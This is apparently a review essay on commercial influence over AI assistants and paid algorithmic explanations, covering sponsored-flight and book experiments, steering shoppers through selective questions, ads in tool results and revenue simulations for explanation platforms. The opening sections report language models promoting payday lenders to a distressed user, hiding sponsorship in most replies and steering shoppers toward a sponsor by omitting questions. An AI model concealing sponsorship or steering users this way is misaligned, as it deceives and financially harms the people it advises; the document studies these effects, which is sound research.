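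A table could still help because the customer can read the prices herself, a benefit the experiment didn't measure. Explanations have mostly helped people judge advice when they pointed to something checkable, and fares are easy to check on the airlines' own sites. But the customer has to think to ask for a table, and a person in financial distress may not. Maier and colleagues found that the ten models promoted payday lenders to such a person in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. They didn't try the customer requests, such as asking for a table, in that test.

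They also found that the measurements were surprisingly sensitive to how the replies were classified. The researchers used other language models as classifiers, and the sponsored rate for the same 1,000 replies was 47% or 71% depending on the classifier. In an early version of the analysis, the classifier had access to each assistant's private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors. It therefore counted the sponsorship as disclosed, even though the customer would never have seen that text. This made the rate of concealment appear to be only 3%. After the correction, the ten models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 72% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

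### Steering with questions

An assistant can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones, each scored out of ten on three features, which could be sound, comfort and battery life. Pair A scores 9 for sound, 4 for comfort and 6 for battery life. Pair B scores 4, 10 and 6, and costs slightly more.

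Suppose a shopper choosing headphones cares most about sound, somewhat about comfort and hardly at all about battery life. Pair A is clearly better for her, but the maker of Pair B is a sponsor, so the assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more to her. She truthfully answers comfort, and the assistant recommends Pair B. It could explain that she said comfort mattered more and that Pair B is more comfortable. That would be true, and faithful to how the assistant made its choice, but it would leave out that the assistant steered her by not asking about sound.

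Li tested this in September 2026 on 40 cases with simulated shoppers. Li used one model to question the shopper and a separate model, which had no information about who the sponsor was, to make the recommendation. With neutral questions, the second model recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time. When Li instructed the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit the rival's, the rate rose to 70%. Twelve of the 40 shoppers got a worse product for their needs and none got a better one. Another model judged a sample of 20 of these conversations and rated every recommendation as consistent with what the shopper had said.

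A milder instruction, which told the first model that the platform would profit from one product but asked it to remain helpful, had no effect. The model steered shoppers only when explicitly ordered to. The shoppers were also simple formulas with fixed preferences. A real person who cares about sound might well mention it without being asked, and in the experiment one more neutral question eliminated nearly all of the harm.

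### Why labels may do little

Advertising rules rely heavily on labels, both in the EU's Digital Services Act and in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission requires clear and conspicuous disclosure. But in the book experiment, a warning and labels reduced sponsored choices only from 61.2% to 55.5%. This suggests that labels leave most of the persuasion intact, though it doesn't prove that they are useless. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, and the two groups took part a few weeks apart.

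Research on human advisers offers a reason to expect this. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when they were high. Among advisers who profited from high estimates, those who had to disclose this suggested higher values than those who did not. The estimators discounted the advice somewhat when the conflict was disclosed, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure made their estimates worse.

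Disclosure caused two problems here. Advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or may have wanted to make up for the fact that they expected estimators to discount their advice. Estimators knew the advice was biased but not by how much, and they had already heard a number that was hard to ignore.

Apart from occasionally presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality, the labelled assistants wrote much the same things as the unlabelled ones, so extra exaggeration doesn't explain why the labels had so little effect. The estimators' problem is a better explanation, because a shopper who sees the label still can't tell what the assistant would have written about the book if nobody had sponsored it. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't take them into account when they judged the assistant's reasons. Readers also couldn't learn from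 a "Sponsored" tag on one book that the assistant had undersold the four books beside it, which was one of its main tactics.

But shoppers in this experiment had little reason to avoid labelled books, which were as good as the others. People might take more notice of a label on a flight that costs twice as much. Some participants may also have seen the labels and decided that openly labelled promotion wasn't "bias", which would help explain why the detection score was only 35.1%.

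Sometimes the sponsored label never reaches the user. Assistants increasingly call outside tools, such as a shop's product search, which can return paid results. Pouryousef and colleagues examined tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to assistants. They found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of the 101,363 servers they could inspect, but only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements they collected were explicitly labelled as sponsored. Even when a label is present, the model receives it as ordinary text and may leave it out of its answer, as the travel assistants usually did. The researchers propose a standard field that marks each paid item, so that the app can display the label whatever the model writes.

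Separating advertisements from the model's own reasons may protect people better than labelling biased reasons. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the model first writes its answer without advertisements. An auction then inserts marked advertisements between the paragraphs, in wording that the company has screened in advance. The book experiment partly supports this idea, because sponsored books gained little when the assistant displayed them first but described every book neutrally. Customers may still dislike the advertisements. In a small 2025 survey by Xu and colleagues, 64.6% of 48 people found advertisements in a chatbot's responses unacceptable, and 4.2% found them acceptable.

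### Whether general assistants favour the buyer

In *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (November 2026), Tannenbaum argues that assistants such as ChatGPT are poor salespeople and that this is probably good for their users. A general assistant compares options and leaves people free to buy nothing, whereas a seller pushes them towards the next step in a sale. Tannenbaum searched for stock phrases in 279 replies to people who had asked for help with a purchase or a recommendation. About 23% contained a phrase like "I recommend", and none contained a phrase like "add to cart" or "book a demo".

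This is weak evidence that the advice favours the buyer. An assistant can steer people towards a sponsor without telling them to add anything to a cart. The conversations also took place between April 2023 and July 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertisements. The models that favoured sponsored flights were mostly general-purpose models acting on a hint from the operator. Whether such a model serves the buyer seems to depend a good deal on who writes its instructions.

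Tannenbaum also tested GPT-5 nano, a small model, on five invented sales scenarios, once as a general assistant and once as a responsible sales representative. The sales instructions made it propose a concrete next step in all five cases instead of two, but it clearly chose the right product in only three cases under either set of instructions. One customer wanted an office but said they might outgrow it after six months. The general assistant didn't settle on a recommendation, while the sales version recommended a 24-month contract and offered to lock it in. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but they illustrate how a seller's confidence can make bad advice worse.

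Tannenbaum's firm has commercial ties to Javo, an AI sales agent, so it benefits if shops conclude that ChatGPT can't sell for them. Still, the paper sensibly recommends that merchants use a separate, openly commercial sales agent and leave general assistants to advise buyers. ChatGPT may make these roles harder to tell apart. In January, OpenAI said that users might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions directly. In its example, ChatGPT gives travel advice to someone planning a trip to Santa Fe, then shows her a sponsored listing for holiday cottages. She can ask about the cottages in a chat window that looks much like the one where she got the advice.

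## A proposal to sell advertisements beside explanations

Banks and employers could also sell advertisements beside their explanations of why they turned someone down. Travis Greene, Sofie Goethals, David Martens and Galit Shmueli worked out how such a market might operate in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (2023), a preprint subtitled "A Double-edged Sword". They estimated the market's potential revenue, then simulated how a lender might distort its explanations to earn more. The journal *AI & Society* published a version of the work in 2025 as *Monetization could corrupt algorithmic explanations*, a title that mentions only the risk.

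### How the explanation platform would work

In the paper's main example, Sally applies for a job at a technology company, whose model rejects her. The company's data scientists generate five counterfactual explanations. She would have got an interview if she had known Python, if she had an MBA from a top business school, if she had three more years of experience, if she had spoken German and had one more year of experience, or if she had been three years older.

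Suppose the company picks the Python explanation and sends it to an "explanation platform", a marketplace where advertisers have already said how much they will pay to reach people whose explanations contain particular keywords. The platform holds an auction lasting at most a tenth of a second. Sally then sees the rejection, the explanation and an advertisement for a 60-day Python course together. If she clicks the advertisement, the course provider pays, and the platform shares the money with the company that rejected her. Greene and colleagues compare this to Google's AdSense, which gives websites 68% of the revenue from the advertisements they show. In lending, the bidders might be bankruptcy lawyers and debt consolidation firms.

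The company could instead submit all five explanations and show Sally whichever attracted the highest bid. Greene and colleagues doubt that organisations making important decisions would give advertisers so much control. But a company that knows which keywords sell well could itself choose the explanation and get nearly the same result.

The platform might also make explanations vaguer. Lenders record income in different ways, so advertising would be easier to sell against a standard phrase such as "increase in income" than against "$4,000 more a month". The standard phrase reveals less about the applicant to advertisers, but it omits how much more she needs to earn.

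### The case for the platform

When the preprint appeared, few companies explained automated decisions to consumers, despite legal pressure and much research. Greene and colleagues suggest this is because explanations cost money to produce, few people know they may have a right to one, and an explanation can reveal trade secrets or help someone challenge the decision. Companies could charge for explanations, as credit-reporting firms charge for repeat reports, but Greene and colleagues think this would earn too little to make explanations common. Advertising paid for search engines and social networks, so perhaps it could pay for explanations. Most job applicants hear little or nothing about why they failed, and Sally would probably rather have an explanation with an advertisement than no explanation.

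To see how much money might be involved, Greene and colleagues start with credit cards in the United States, where they count about 15.1 million refused applications a year. They expect refused applicants to behave like people using a search engine, because both are looking for a way to get something they want. On average, 2.56% of people who see a finance advertisement beside search results click on it, and each click costs the advertiser $3.44. The estimate is therefore

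15.1 million × 0.0256 × $3.44 ≈ $1.33 million a year.

Approved applicants would add about $270,000. They have less reason to click, so Greene and colleagues assume the rates for ordinary display advertisements, which 0.52% of viewers click, at $0.86 per click. The count of refusals contains a small error. The quarterly figures behind it give 15.5 million a year, but using that number raises the first estimate only to $1.37 million.

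The comparison with search raises more doubt. Someone who searches for a Python course already wants one, whereas Sally doesn't know that Python would help until she reads the explanation. If advertisers valued refused applicants no more than people who see display advertisements, all 15.1 million refusals would bring in only about $68,000. But Greene and colleagues expect high prices where a customer may be about to make a long-term commitment, such as buying insurance.

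Even $1.33 million is very little for a whole country's credit-card lenders. It comes to about 9 cents per refused applicant, or 6 cents if the platform keeps the same share as AdSense. That would hardly persuade a bank to offer explanations it considers legally risky. American lenders must already tell refused applicants the principal reasons, so many of the advertisements would appear beside explanations that people get anyway. The estimates for other fields are similarly small, at about $2.3 million a year for all American college applications and $150,000 for the three million job applications Google receives.

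### Three ways to earn more

The first way is to choose the explanation that earns the most from advertisements. If business schools pay more per click than Python teachers, the company has a reason to tell Sally about the MBA. This explanation is as true as the one about Python, but following it would take far more of her time and money.

A provider would usually have something to sell. Goethals and colleagues point out that it could include any of the Australian loan applicant's features in the explanation by switching between algorithms.

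The auction might do some good here. Nobody would bid to advertise beside "be three years older", so the auction would discourage some useless explanations. A high price per click also earns nothing if nobody clicks. Suppose a click is worth $3 to a Python teacher and $30 to a business school. If 4% of applicants click on the Python advertisement, it earns the platform 12 cents per applicant, and the MBA advertisement earns more only if over 0.4% click on it. People who can't afford an MBA may not click. But the auction is biased against changes that cost nothing. A refused borrower might have qualified by asking for a smaller loan, and no advertiser will pay to appear beside that advice.

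A second way is to pad the explanation with changes that the applicant doesn't need to make. Greene and colleagues call these "spam explanations" and compare them to selling a customer an extended warranty she is unlikely to need. If Sally learned Python and took a German course, she would usually still get the interview, so the company could say it had told her nothing false. However, a proper counterfactual explanation contains no more changes than necessary. Goethals and colleagues therefore treat padding as going further than choosing among correct explanations.

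Padding is easier to catch than biased selection. An inspector with access to the model can show that the German course is padding by removing it from Sally's explanation and checking that the decision still changes. The inspector would find nothing wrong with the MBA this way, because the MBA would have been enough to change the decision.

The third way is to refuse more people, since advertisers pay more to reach them. This harms applicants more directly, because some lose a loan or an interview they would otherwise have got. A company could also save money by not testing its model properly. Greene and colleagues imagine a recruitment firm that accepts a model little better than guessing because it earns more from advertisements than from finding good candidates.

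### The credit simulation

Greene and colleagues tested these strategies on the German Credit data. They trained a random forest to decide who gets credit and applied it to 330 people who weren't in the training data. They then used DiCE, an algorithm that can favour chosen features, to generate a counterfactual explanation for each person, whether approved or refused. An approved applicant's explanation shows which changes in her circumstances, and how large, would have led to a refusal.

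They kept the click rates and prices from the revenue estimate but assumed that four features (property, housing, telephone and employment) were worth ten times as much as the rest. A click from a refused applicant was therefore worth $34.40 if her explanation mentioned at least one of them, and $3.44 if it didn't. For approved applicants, the prices were $8.60 and $0.86. (The preprint's table of assumptions has these prices under the wrong headings, but the results match the text.) They then scaled the revenue up from 330 people to 75.5 million card applications a year.

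They picked features by telling DiCE to look first for explanations that used only the four expensive ones. They padded explanations by adding "telephone" to any that lacked it. They refused more people by raising the model's approval threshold from a 50% to an 80% probability of being a good borrower.

The revenue figures imply how many people the model refused and how many explanations contained an expensive feature. The last two columns show the results recalculated from these counts with a smaller price gap.

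| Strategy | Refused, out of 330 | Revenue, tenfold price gap (as published) | Revenue, twofold gap | Revenue, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 41 | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Picking expensive features | 41 | $9.4 million | $2.0 million | $1.1 million |
| Padding | 41 | $11.2 million | $2.2 million | $1.1 million |
| Refusing more people | 218 | $14.7 million | $5.6 million | $4.5 million |
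| Padding and refusing more people | 218 | $45.1 million | $9.0 million | $4.5 million |

The gains from picking and padding depend entirely on the price gap. Picking more than doubles revenue with a tenfold gap, adds 37% with a twofold gap, and adds nothing with no gap. Greene and colleagues say the range of prices in Google's keyword planner roughly supports a tenfold gap. Some keywords could plausibly cost ten times as much as others, but the range doesn't show that "telephone" would be one of the expensive ones.

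Refusing more people would quadruple revenue even if every feature were worth the same, because the simulation treats a refused applicant as worth almost 20 times as much as an approved one. That difference comes from the comparison with search advertising, so it would shrink or disappear if refused applicants were less eager to click.

Picking worked almost as well as padding on refused applicants. Without manipulation, 15 of their 41 explanations contained an expensive feature. Picking raised this to 39, and padding to all 41. Most of padding's advantage came from approved applicants, for whom DiCE often couldn't find an explanation that used only expensive features. A lender that advertised only to refused applicants would therefore gain about 5% by padding instead of picking, and would be much easier to catch.

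The simulation also assumes that advertisers keep paying the same prices whatever the lender does. If lenders mentioned telephones to everyone, phone companies would pay for clicks from many people who already had a suitable phone, and would presumably bid less. Greene and colleagues note that advertising platforms already score advertisements for quality and relevance, which could limit this kind of abuse. They also acknowledge that their calculation of revenue from extra refusals leaves out what the lender would lose by turning away good borrowers.

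### Whether a lender would turn away good customers

That loss is likely to be much larger than the gain. The combined strategy raises refusals from 41 to 218, or from 12% of applicants to 66%. For each additional person it refuses, the lender gets 88 cents in advertising revenue instead of the 4 cents it would have got by approving her. If she would have borrowed $1,000 for a year at 20% interest, the lender gives up $200 to gain 84 cents, some of which goes to the platform.

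Advertising could still affect people near the cut-off, on whom the lender expects to make almost nothing. Suppose it earns $100 from each customer who repays and loses $500 on each who defaults. The documentation for the German Credit data recommends this ratio of costs. The lender breaks even on an applicant with an 83.33% chance of repaying, so it should approve anyone above that. If it earns an extra 84 cents from advertisements on each refusal, the best cut-off rises to about 83.47%. If 2% of applicants fall within each percentage point around there, about 3 in every 1,000 applicants would be refused a card because of the advertisements.

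With these costs, the simulated lender's original cut-off of 50% is far too low, because the lender would lose an average of $200 on each applicant who only just passed. Raising the cut-off to 80% would be sensible even without advertising, so the simulation doesn't separate refusals made for advertising revenue from those made to avoid bad loans.

Higher prices would make greed a bigger problem. Greene and colleagues cite a top price of $320 for a click on a finance advertisement. If every explanation attracted that price, each refusal would bring in about $8.19 and the best cut-off would rise to 84.7%. But very few keywords are that expensive, and a lender that refused people to earn advertising revenue would take a large legal risk for a few dollars per person.

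Picking expensive features is a more realistic worry because the lender only has to change a setting and doesn't lose any good borrowers. At the simulation's prices, it raises revenue by 46 cents per refused applicant. The lender may want the applicant back once she qualifies, and Greene and colleagues expect concern for reputation to restrain companies that plan to stay in business. But neither consideration restrains the lender much when the applicant never sees the explanations it rejected.

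### Providers with less to lose

Some organisations lose nothing when they refuse people. Greene and colleagues suggest that a fraudster could advertise jobs that don't exist, reject everyone who applies, and collect the revenue from advertisements beside the explanations. Scammers already post fake jobs to steal applicants' personal information, so they already have a way to find victims.

At the preprint's average prices for employment advertising, each rejection would earn about 5 cents. A fraudster whose fake job attracted 1,000 applicants would make about $49, or $490 if the explanations contained keywords worth ten times as much. The scheme would be profitable only if attracting each applicant cost less than the fraudster earned from the rejection, but someone who could post thousands of fake jobs cheaply might make a living from it. The platform could exclude such people by checking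 that employers are real and sometimes hire. But it would also have a reason not to, because it would take a share of the revenue from every fake rejection.

Universities are a less convincing example. Greene and colleagues observe that some universities benefit from rejecting applicants, because high rejection rates improve their rankings and attract more applicants, who pay application fees. But an advertisement would add about 9 cents per rejected applicant, while a $50 application fee brings in more than 500 times as much. A university willing to encourage hopeless applications for money already has a much stronger incentive in the fees.

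The incentive to reject applicants would be stronger for a recruitment firm that employers pay per application. Unlike a firm paid for each successful hire, it loses no money when it rejects a good candidate. It earns the same fee whatever it decides, so advertising would give it a reason to prefer rejection. The employer might eventually notice that it was interviewing poor candidates, but it would never meet the good ones that the firm had rejected.

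A company might also supply explanations for decisions that someone else makes. Goethals and colleagues note that the explanation provider doesn't always own the model and may have no power to change it. Such a company couldn't make the model refuse more people, but it could choose which explanation each person received. It would also have less reason than the bank to care whether an applicant ever qualified for a loan.

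## Whether a commercial motive corrupts an explanation

Suppose the technology company that rejected Sally tells her that she would have got an interview if she had known Python. This is true, and it is the most useful of the five available explanations. The company would have chosen it without being paid, but it explains its rejections only because a Python school pays to advertise beside the explanations. Many people will feel that something is wrong, although Sally has received the same explanation a more high-minded employer would have sent. At least four arguments support that feeling, and they are not all objections to the same thing.

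### Respect for the person

In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene and colleagues ask whether a paid-for explanation is close to a contradiction in terms. They understand European data-protection law as resting on an ethics of rights, in which people explain their decisions to others out of respect for them as persons, an idea they trace to Kant. Critics may feel that advertising debases this motive. The argument can be set out like this:

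1. An organisation that makes an important decision about a person owes her an explanation, because she can understand reasons and respond to them.
2. What one owes out of respect, one must give out of respect.
3. A company that explains for money doesn't explain out of respect.
4. So it hasn't given her what it owes.

Step 3 ignores mixed motives, but step 2 is the more serious weakness, and Kant himself gives a counterexample to it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. The shopkeeper does this because honesty is good for business. Kant thinks his conduct has no moral worth, but it is still what duty requires. The child paid a fair price and has not been wronged. Similarly, a company that explains honestly for profit deserves no praise, but it has given Sally the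 explanation it owed her.

One could reply that explanations are more like apologies than prices, since a paid apology is hardly an apology. Whether this is right depends on what explanations are for. The motive matters a great deal if they mainly express respect. But if they mainly help Sally contest the decision or do better next time, she needs correct information, which is equally useful to her whatever the company's motive.

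Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, takes something like the second view. She bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent your interests to people who make decisions about you and to plan around their rules. She would allow experts who charge nothing to provide the explanation in place of the decision-maker, whereas an employer could hardly delegate an apology.

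Kant also wrote that we must never treat people merely as means. "Merely" matters because people use one another all the time, as Sally would use an employer to earn a salary. O'Neill proposed in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985) that we use someone as a mere means when we involve her in a plan to which she couldn't in principle consent. Deception is the clearest case, since a plan to deceive someone works only if she doesn't know about it.

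Sally could consent to receiving the Python explanation while her would-be employer earns a few cents from an advertisement in plain view. But if the employer recommended an MBA because business schools pay more, and let her believe this was its best advice, she couldn't consent, because the plan would fail as soon as she understood it. The employer wants money in both cases, but it uses her as a mere means only in the second.

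A company that refuses to explain unless Sally watches an advertisement is harder to judge, because the judgment depends on whether it owes her an explanation. If it does, it is acting like a debtor who demands a fee before repaying. Otherwise, it is making her an offer.

### Profit and the choice among explanations

A different argument works even if nobody owes Sally anything:

1. The provider can choose among many technically acceptable explanations.
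2. Some of them help the recipient much more than others.
3. The most profitable explanation is often not the most helpful.
4. The recipient rarely finds out what else the provider could have told her.
5. So a provider that explains for profit will tend to give worse explanations than someone choosing on her behalf.

Greene and colleagues compare choosing explanations for profit to "search diversion", the economists' term for steering customers away from what they came for and towards something more profitable. They cite an investigation that found fossil-fuel-related firms paid for about 20% of the advertisements on Google searches about the climate.

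They also foresee a subtler problem. A provider that doesn't yet know which explanations sell might give some applicants explanations it considers second-best, just to learn what advertisers will pay. Sally could then spend a year following advice she was given as part of a pricing experiment.

This problem comes from conflicts of interest, and money is a common cause of them but not the only one. A government agency may prefer the explanation least likely to lead to an appeal, and a hospital the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. When the most helpful explanation also pays best, as Python might for Sally, the profit motive does no harm.

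Reputation may restrain providers, but only if people find out that they choose explanations for profit. In the credit simulation, picking the explanations with the most valuable keywords earned a lender 46 cents more per refused applicant, or $460,000 a year with a million refusals. If a scandal would cost that lender $10 million, the risk should deter it only if the chance of a scandal is above 4.6% a year. The chance may well be lower when every explanation is true and each applicant sees only her own.

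Competition is also unlikely to do much to improve lenders' explanations. People compare lenders by their interest rates, and find out how a lender explains refusals only after it has refused them. A lender known for explaining refusals well would mostly attract applicants who expected to be refused.

Organisations that buy AI systems may not demand explanations either. *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of research on the demand for explanations, reports that people sometimes avoid explanations to protect their image. It concludes that voluntary markets may supply too few explanations, even where they would correct costly errors.

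The remaining option is for a regulator to require companies to explain more, which would leave them less to hide. But some economists think this could hurt the people it is meant to help.

### How compulsory explanation could hurt buyers

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model a market with two firms, such as lenders that use AI to assess applications. The journal *Marketing Science* later published a version of the paper. In the 2022 preprint, a customer's benefit from choosing a firm is

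*V* + *θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *ξ*)|*x* − *e*|.

*V* is the product's base value to her, *q* is its quality, *θ* is how much she cares about quality, and *p* is the price. The last term is her loss from getting an explanation that doesn't suit her. The distance between *x* and *e* is how far the firm's kind of explanation is from the kind she needs, and *t* is how much this bothers her. The level of explanation, *ξ*, runs from 0 to 1. If a lender's model uses eight facts about each applicant, a low level might cover two of them and a high level six.

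A regulator sets the level of explanation, then the two firms choose their quality, and finally their prices. Suppose the firms use very different kinds of explanation, and customers choose between them mostly on that basis. When both firms explain little, many customers will pay extra for the one whose explanations suit them. As both explain more, the mismatch matters less, so the firms become interchangeable and have to compete on price.

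The formula implies that both firms charge *t*(1 − *ξ*) in such a market. The table shows the results for 100 customers if *t* is £100 and each firm spends £100 in total on quality. These numbers are invented.

| Level of explanation | Price | Average cost of mismatch per customer | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £100 | £25.00 | £4,900 |
| 50% | £50 | £12.50 | £2,400 |
| 90% | £10 | £2.50 | £400 |
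| 100% | £0 | £0.00 | −£100 |

Customers gain from each increase in explanation as long as the firms stay in business. With full explanation, the firms can't recover what they spent on quality, so they leave, and customers have nothing to buy. The harm comes from the firms leaving, not from the explanations' effect on the people who read them.

The paper's title suggests a stronger case against regulation than the results support. Mohammadi and colleagues find that compulsory explanation generally raises total welfare (firms' profits plus customers' benefits), but they object to requiring full explanation. They also find that unregulated firms may withhold part of the explanation, even though explaining costs them nothing, because withholding it helps them avoid a price war.

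The collapse depends on the firms having no other way to differ. The preprint also describes a market in which one firm sells high quality at a high price, the other sells basic quality for less, and both make a profit. Full explanation removes the mismatch term from the formula, so this outcome should be possible however large *t* is. In the example, the better product would cost about £21 and the basic one about £11. The preprint rules out this outcome when mismatch and quality are costly enough, which is hard to reconcile with its own formula.

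The model also assumes that customers can see quality for themselves and always prefer more explanation. This makes an explanation a product feature, like a longer warranty. It can't reveal that a lender's AI model is bad, because customers already know, and no firm can choose to give a misleading explanation. Every customer buys exactly one product, so no applicants are refused. The model gives regulators a reason to watch how their rules affect prices, but they can't use it to learn whether profit makes explanations worse.

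### People who explain for a living

Doctors, lawyers and auditors all explain things for money, and few people would prefer an unpaid amateur. Payment lets professionals spend years learning what they explain. It would be odd to distrust a surgeon's account of an operation just because she earns a salary.

But their clients don't depend on good motives alone. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland. Her doctor hadn't mentioned the 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, believing that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby was badly injured. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. The rule covers what doctors choose to mention, so a doctor who says nothing false may still be liable for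 leaving out what mattered to the patient.

Money affects medical care despite doctors' duties to their patients. In a 2016 study of births, Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi found that mothers who were doctors were almost 10% less likely to have a caesarean than other mothers. Financial incentives strongly affected how often the other mothers had one, but had little effect on the mothers who were doctors. Patients who could judge the advice for themselves apparently got different advice, or responded to it differently.

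An auditor is supposed to tell investors whether a company's accounts are sound, but the company pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

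Paid professionals can give good explanations when they are required to mention certain things, can be sued if they don't, and can't take money from people whose interests conflict with their client's. A bank explaining why it refused an applicant has few such constraints. The applicant didn't hire the bank and can't dismiss it, and she would struggle to sue over a true but unhelpful letter.

A company that chose Sally's explanation for its advertising value would be more like a doctor whom a drug company pays for each prescription. In the United States, such payments are a crime when a federal health programme covers the drug, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the drug was wrong for the patient.

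### Selling transparency

Some philosophers think that selling certain goods changes what those goods mean to people. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel discusses schools that pay children to read books. The children may read more, but they may also learn to see reading as a chore done for money. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people should value different goods in different ways, and that market norms suit only some goods.

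In *From threat to opportunity*, Sax and Wang (2025) apply this idea to transparency. Companies often refuse to explain their algorithms because users might game them. Sax and Wang observe that some companies now sell help with gaming algorithms. They call this business model "gaming-the-system-as-a-service".

The main example is FICO, which charges borrowers $19.95 for a report based on one credit bureau's data, or $59.85 for all three bureaus. Buyers learn how much each factor counts, such as 35% for payment history, and can simulate how 24 different actions would affect their scores. Another example is Tinder Concierge, a service the dating app announced in 2020 at a price of $20 to $50 a month. Tinder's employees would have helped customers improve their profiles, but the company never launched the service in that form.

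Sax and Wang's argument about commodification goes roughly as follows:

1. Citizens need explanations of powerful systems in order to question how those systems treat people.
2. A company that sells explanations presents them as a way for the buyer to get ahead.
3. Buyers come to see them that way too, and ask how to raise their own scores instead of whether the scoring is fair.
4. So selling explanations makes citizens less inclined to hold companies to account.

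Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject this kind of argument in *Markets without Limits* (2016). They hold that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money, and that convention determines what a sale means. The history of life insurance supports their view. Many Americans in the early 19th century thought it shameful to put a price on a life, but buying a policy later became a way of caring for one's family.

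Step 3 resembles Wang's earlier claim that disclosure makes borrowers less critical, and it is just as untested. There is some evidence against it. Americans had been buying credit reports for years when, in 2003, Congress gave them the right to a free copy every year, so paying for reports hadn't stopped people from thinking they were entitled to a free one. A borrower who finds a mistake in her $19.95 report also has a better reason to complain than one who never saw her report.

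But Brennan and Jaworski's principle applies only to what people are free to withhold. A judge may not sell litigants the reasons for a verdict, because she owes them those reasons. If FICO owes borrowers an explanation, it may not charge for it, regardless of what people take the sale to mean.

Sax and Wang also make a better argument that doesn't depend on meanings. A company can charge for help with a system only as long as people find the system hard to understand, so it profits from keeping the system confusing. Greene and colleagues similarly worry that money from explanations would encourage companies to use needlessly opaque models. A company that does this chooses how much there is to explain, as well as which explanation to give.

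Sax and Wang's remaining complaint is that these services are unfair, like video games in which players can buy an advantage. The comparison fits a dating app well, because users are ranked against each other. If everybody bought the same advice, they would all have spent money without moving up. Credit is different, since a borrower who learns to pay her bills on time doesn't lower anyone else's score. But the people who most need the advice are often the least able to pay for it. If advertising funds the explanation, Sally pays nothing for it, though she may not be able to afford what it recommends.

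### Power and public reasons

Sally's letter concerns only her, but the company may have used its model to reject thousands of people. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that explanations matter most at this level. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. To govern is to set, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. Companies can also govern, for example when they decide what people may say on a social network.

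Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter. The town did appoint him, but neither you nor any bystander can verify that, so Lazar doubts that he has any authority over you.

The argument can be applied to commercial explanations as follows:

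1. Some companies use AI to govern people.
2. Governing power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can find out whether those who hold it use it properly and have the right to it.
3. They can find this out only if the powerful can explain their decisions.
4. Explanations that a company picks for profit don't enable them to find it out.
5. So a company that offers only such explanations governs without legitimacy.

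Lazar argues for the first three steps. He thinks companies owe the explanation mainly to the political community, and that it must be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen. A sentence about Python meets none of his requirements, as summarised in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024): those who govern with AI must reveal their decision rules and show that their training data is suitable evidence, that their process is robust, and that they can make the right decisions for the right reasons.

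Vredenburgh is more concerned with the individual, but she wants explanations to have similar content. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs partly because of a model's scores. Bax asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh thinks people in such positions should learn the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, and what people generally need to do to satisfy them.

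Stating the general rule can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It treated people's yearly income as if they had earned it evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. Anyone with seasonal work who knew the method could see the problem without knowing what any official had been thinking.

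People also need reasons because bare facts may mean little to them. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs and learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and wouldn't know they could challenge the use of the test unless the employer had to say why it thought the test was relevant.

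The best objection to the legitimacy argument is that an employer who rejects Sally hardly governs her, since she can apply elsewhere. Vredenburgh limits her right to institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, including private ones that distribute goods important to justice. A single small employer probably doesn't qualify, but a screening model that most employers buy from the same vendor might, and so might a credit score that nearly every lender uses.

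Step 4 is also too broad, because a company might profit from openness. If it published its rules, reasons and test results because customers liked this, citizens could judge it just as well as if it had done so out of public spirit. A charity that told applicants only about Python would leave the public as ignorant as a company that did the same.

### Whether companies owe anyone an explanation

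The arguments from respect and legitimacy, and the objection to charging for explanations, all depend on the assumption that some organisations owe people explanations. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, supports this assumption by arguing that explanations are valuable in themselves, as well as for their results, because systems that nobody can explain may be dehumanising. But something can be valuable without being owed, as a kind word from a stranger is.

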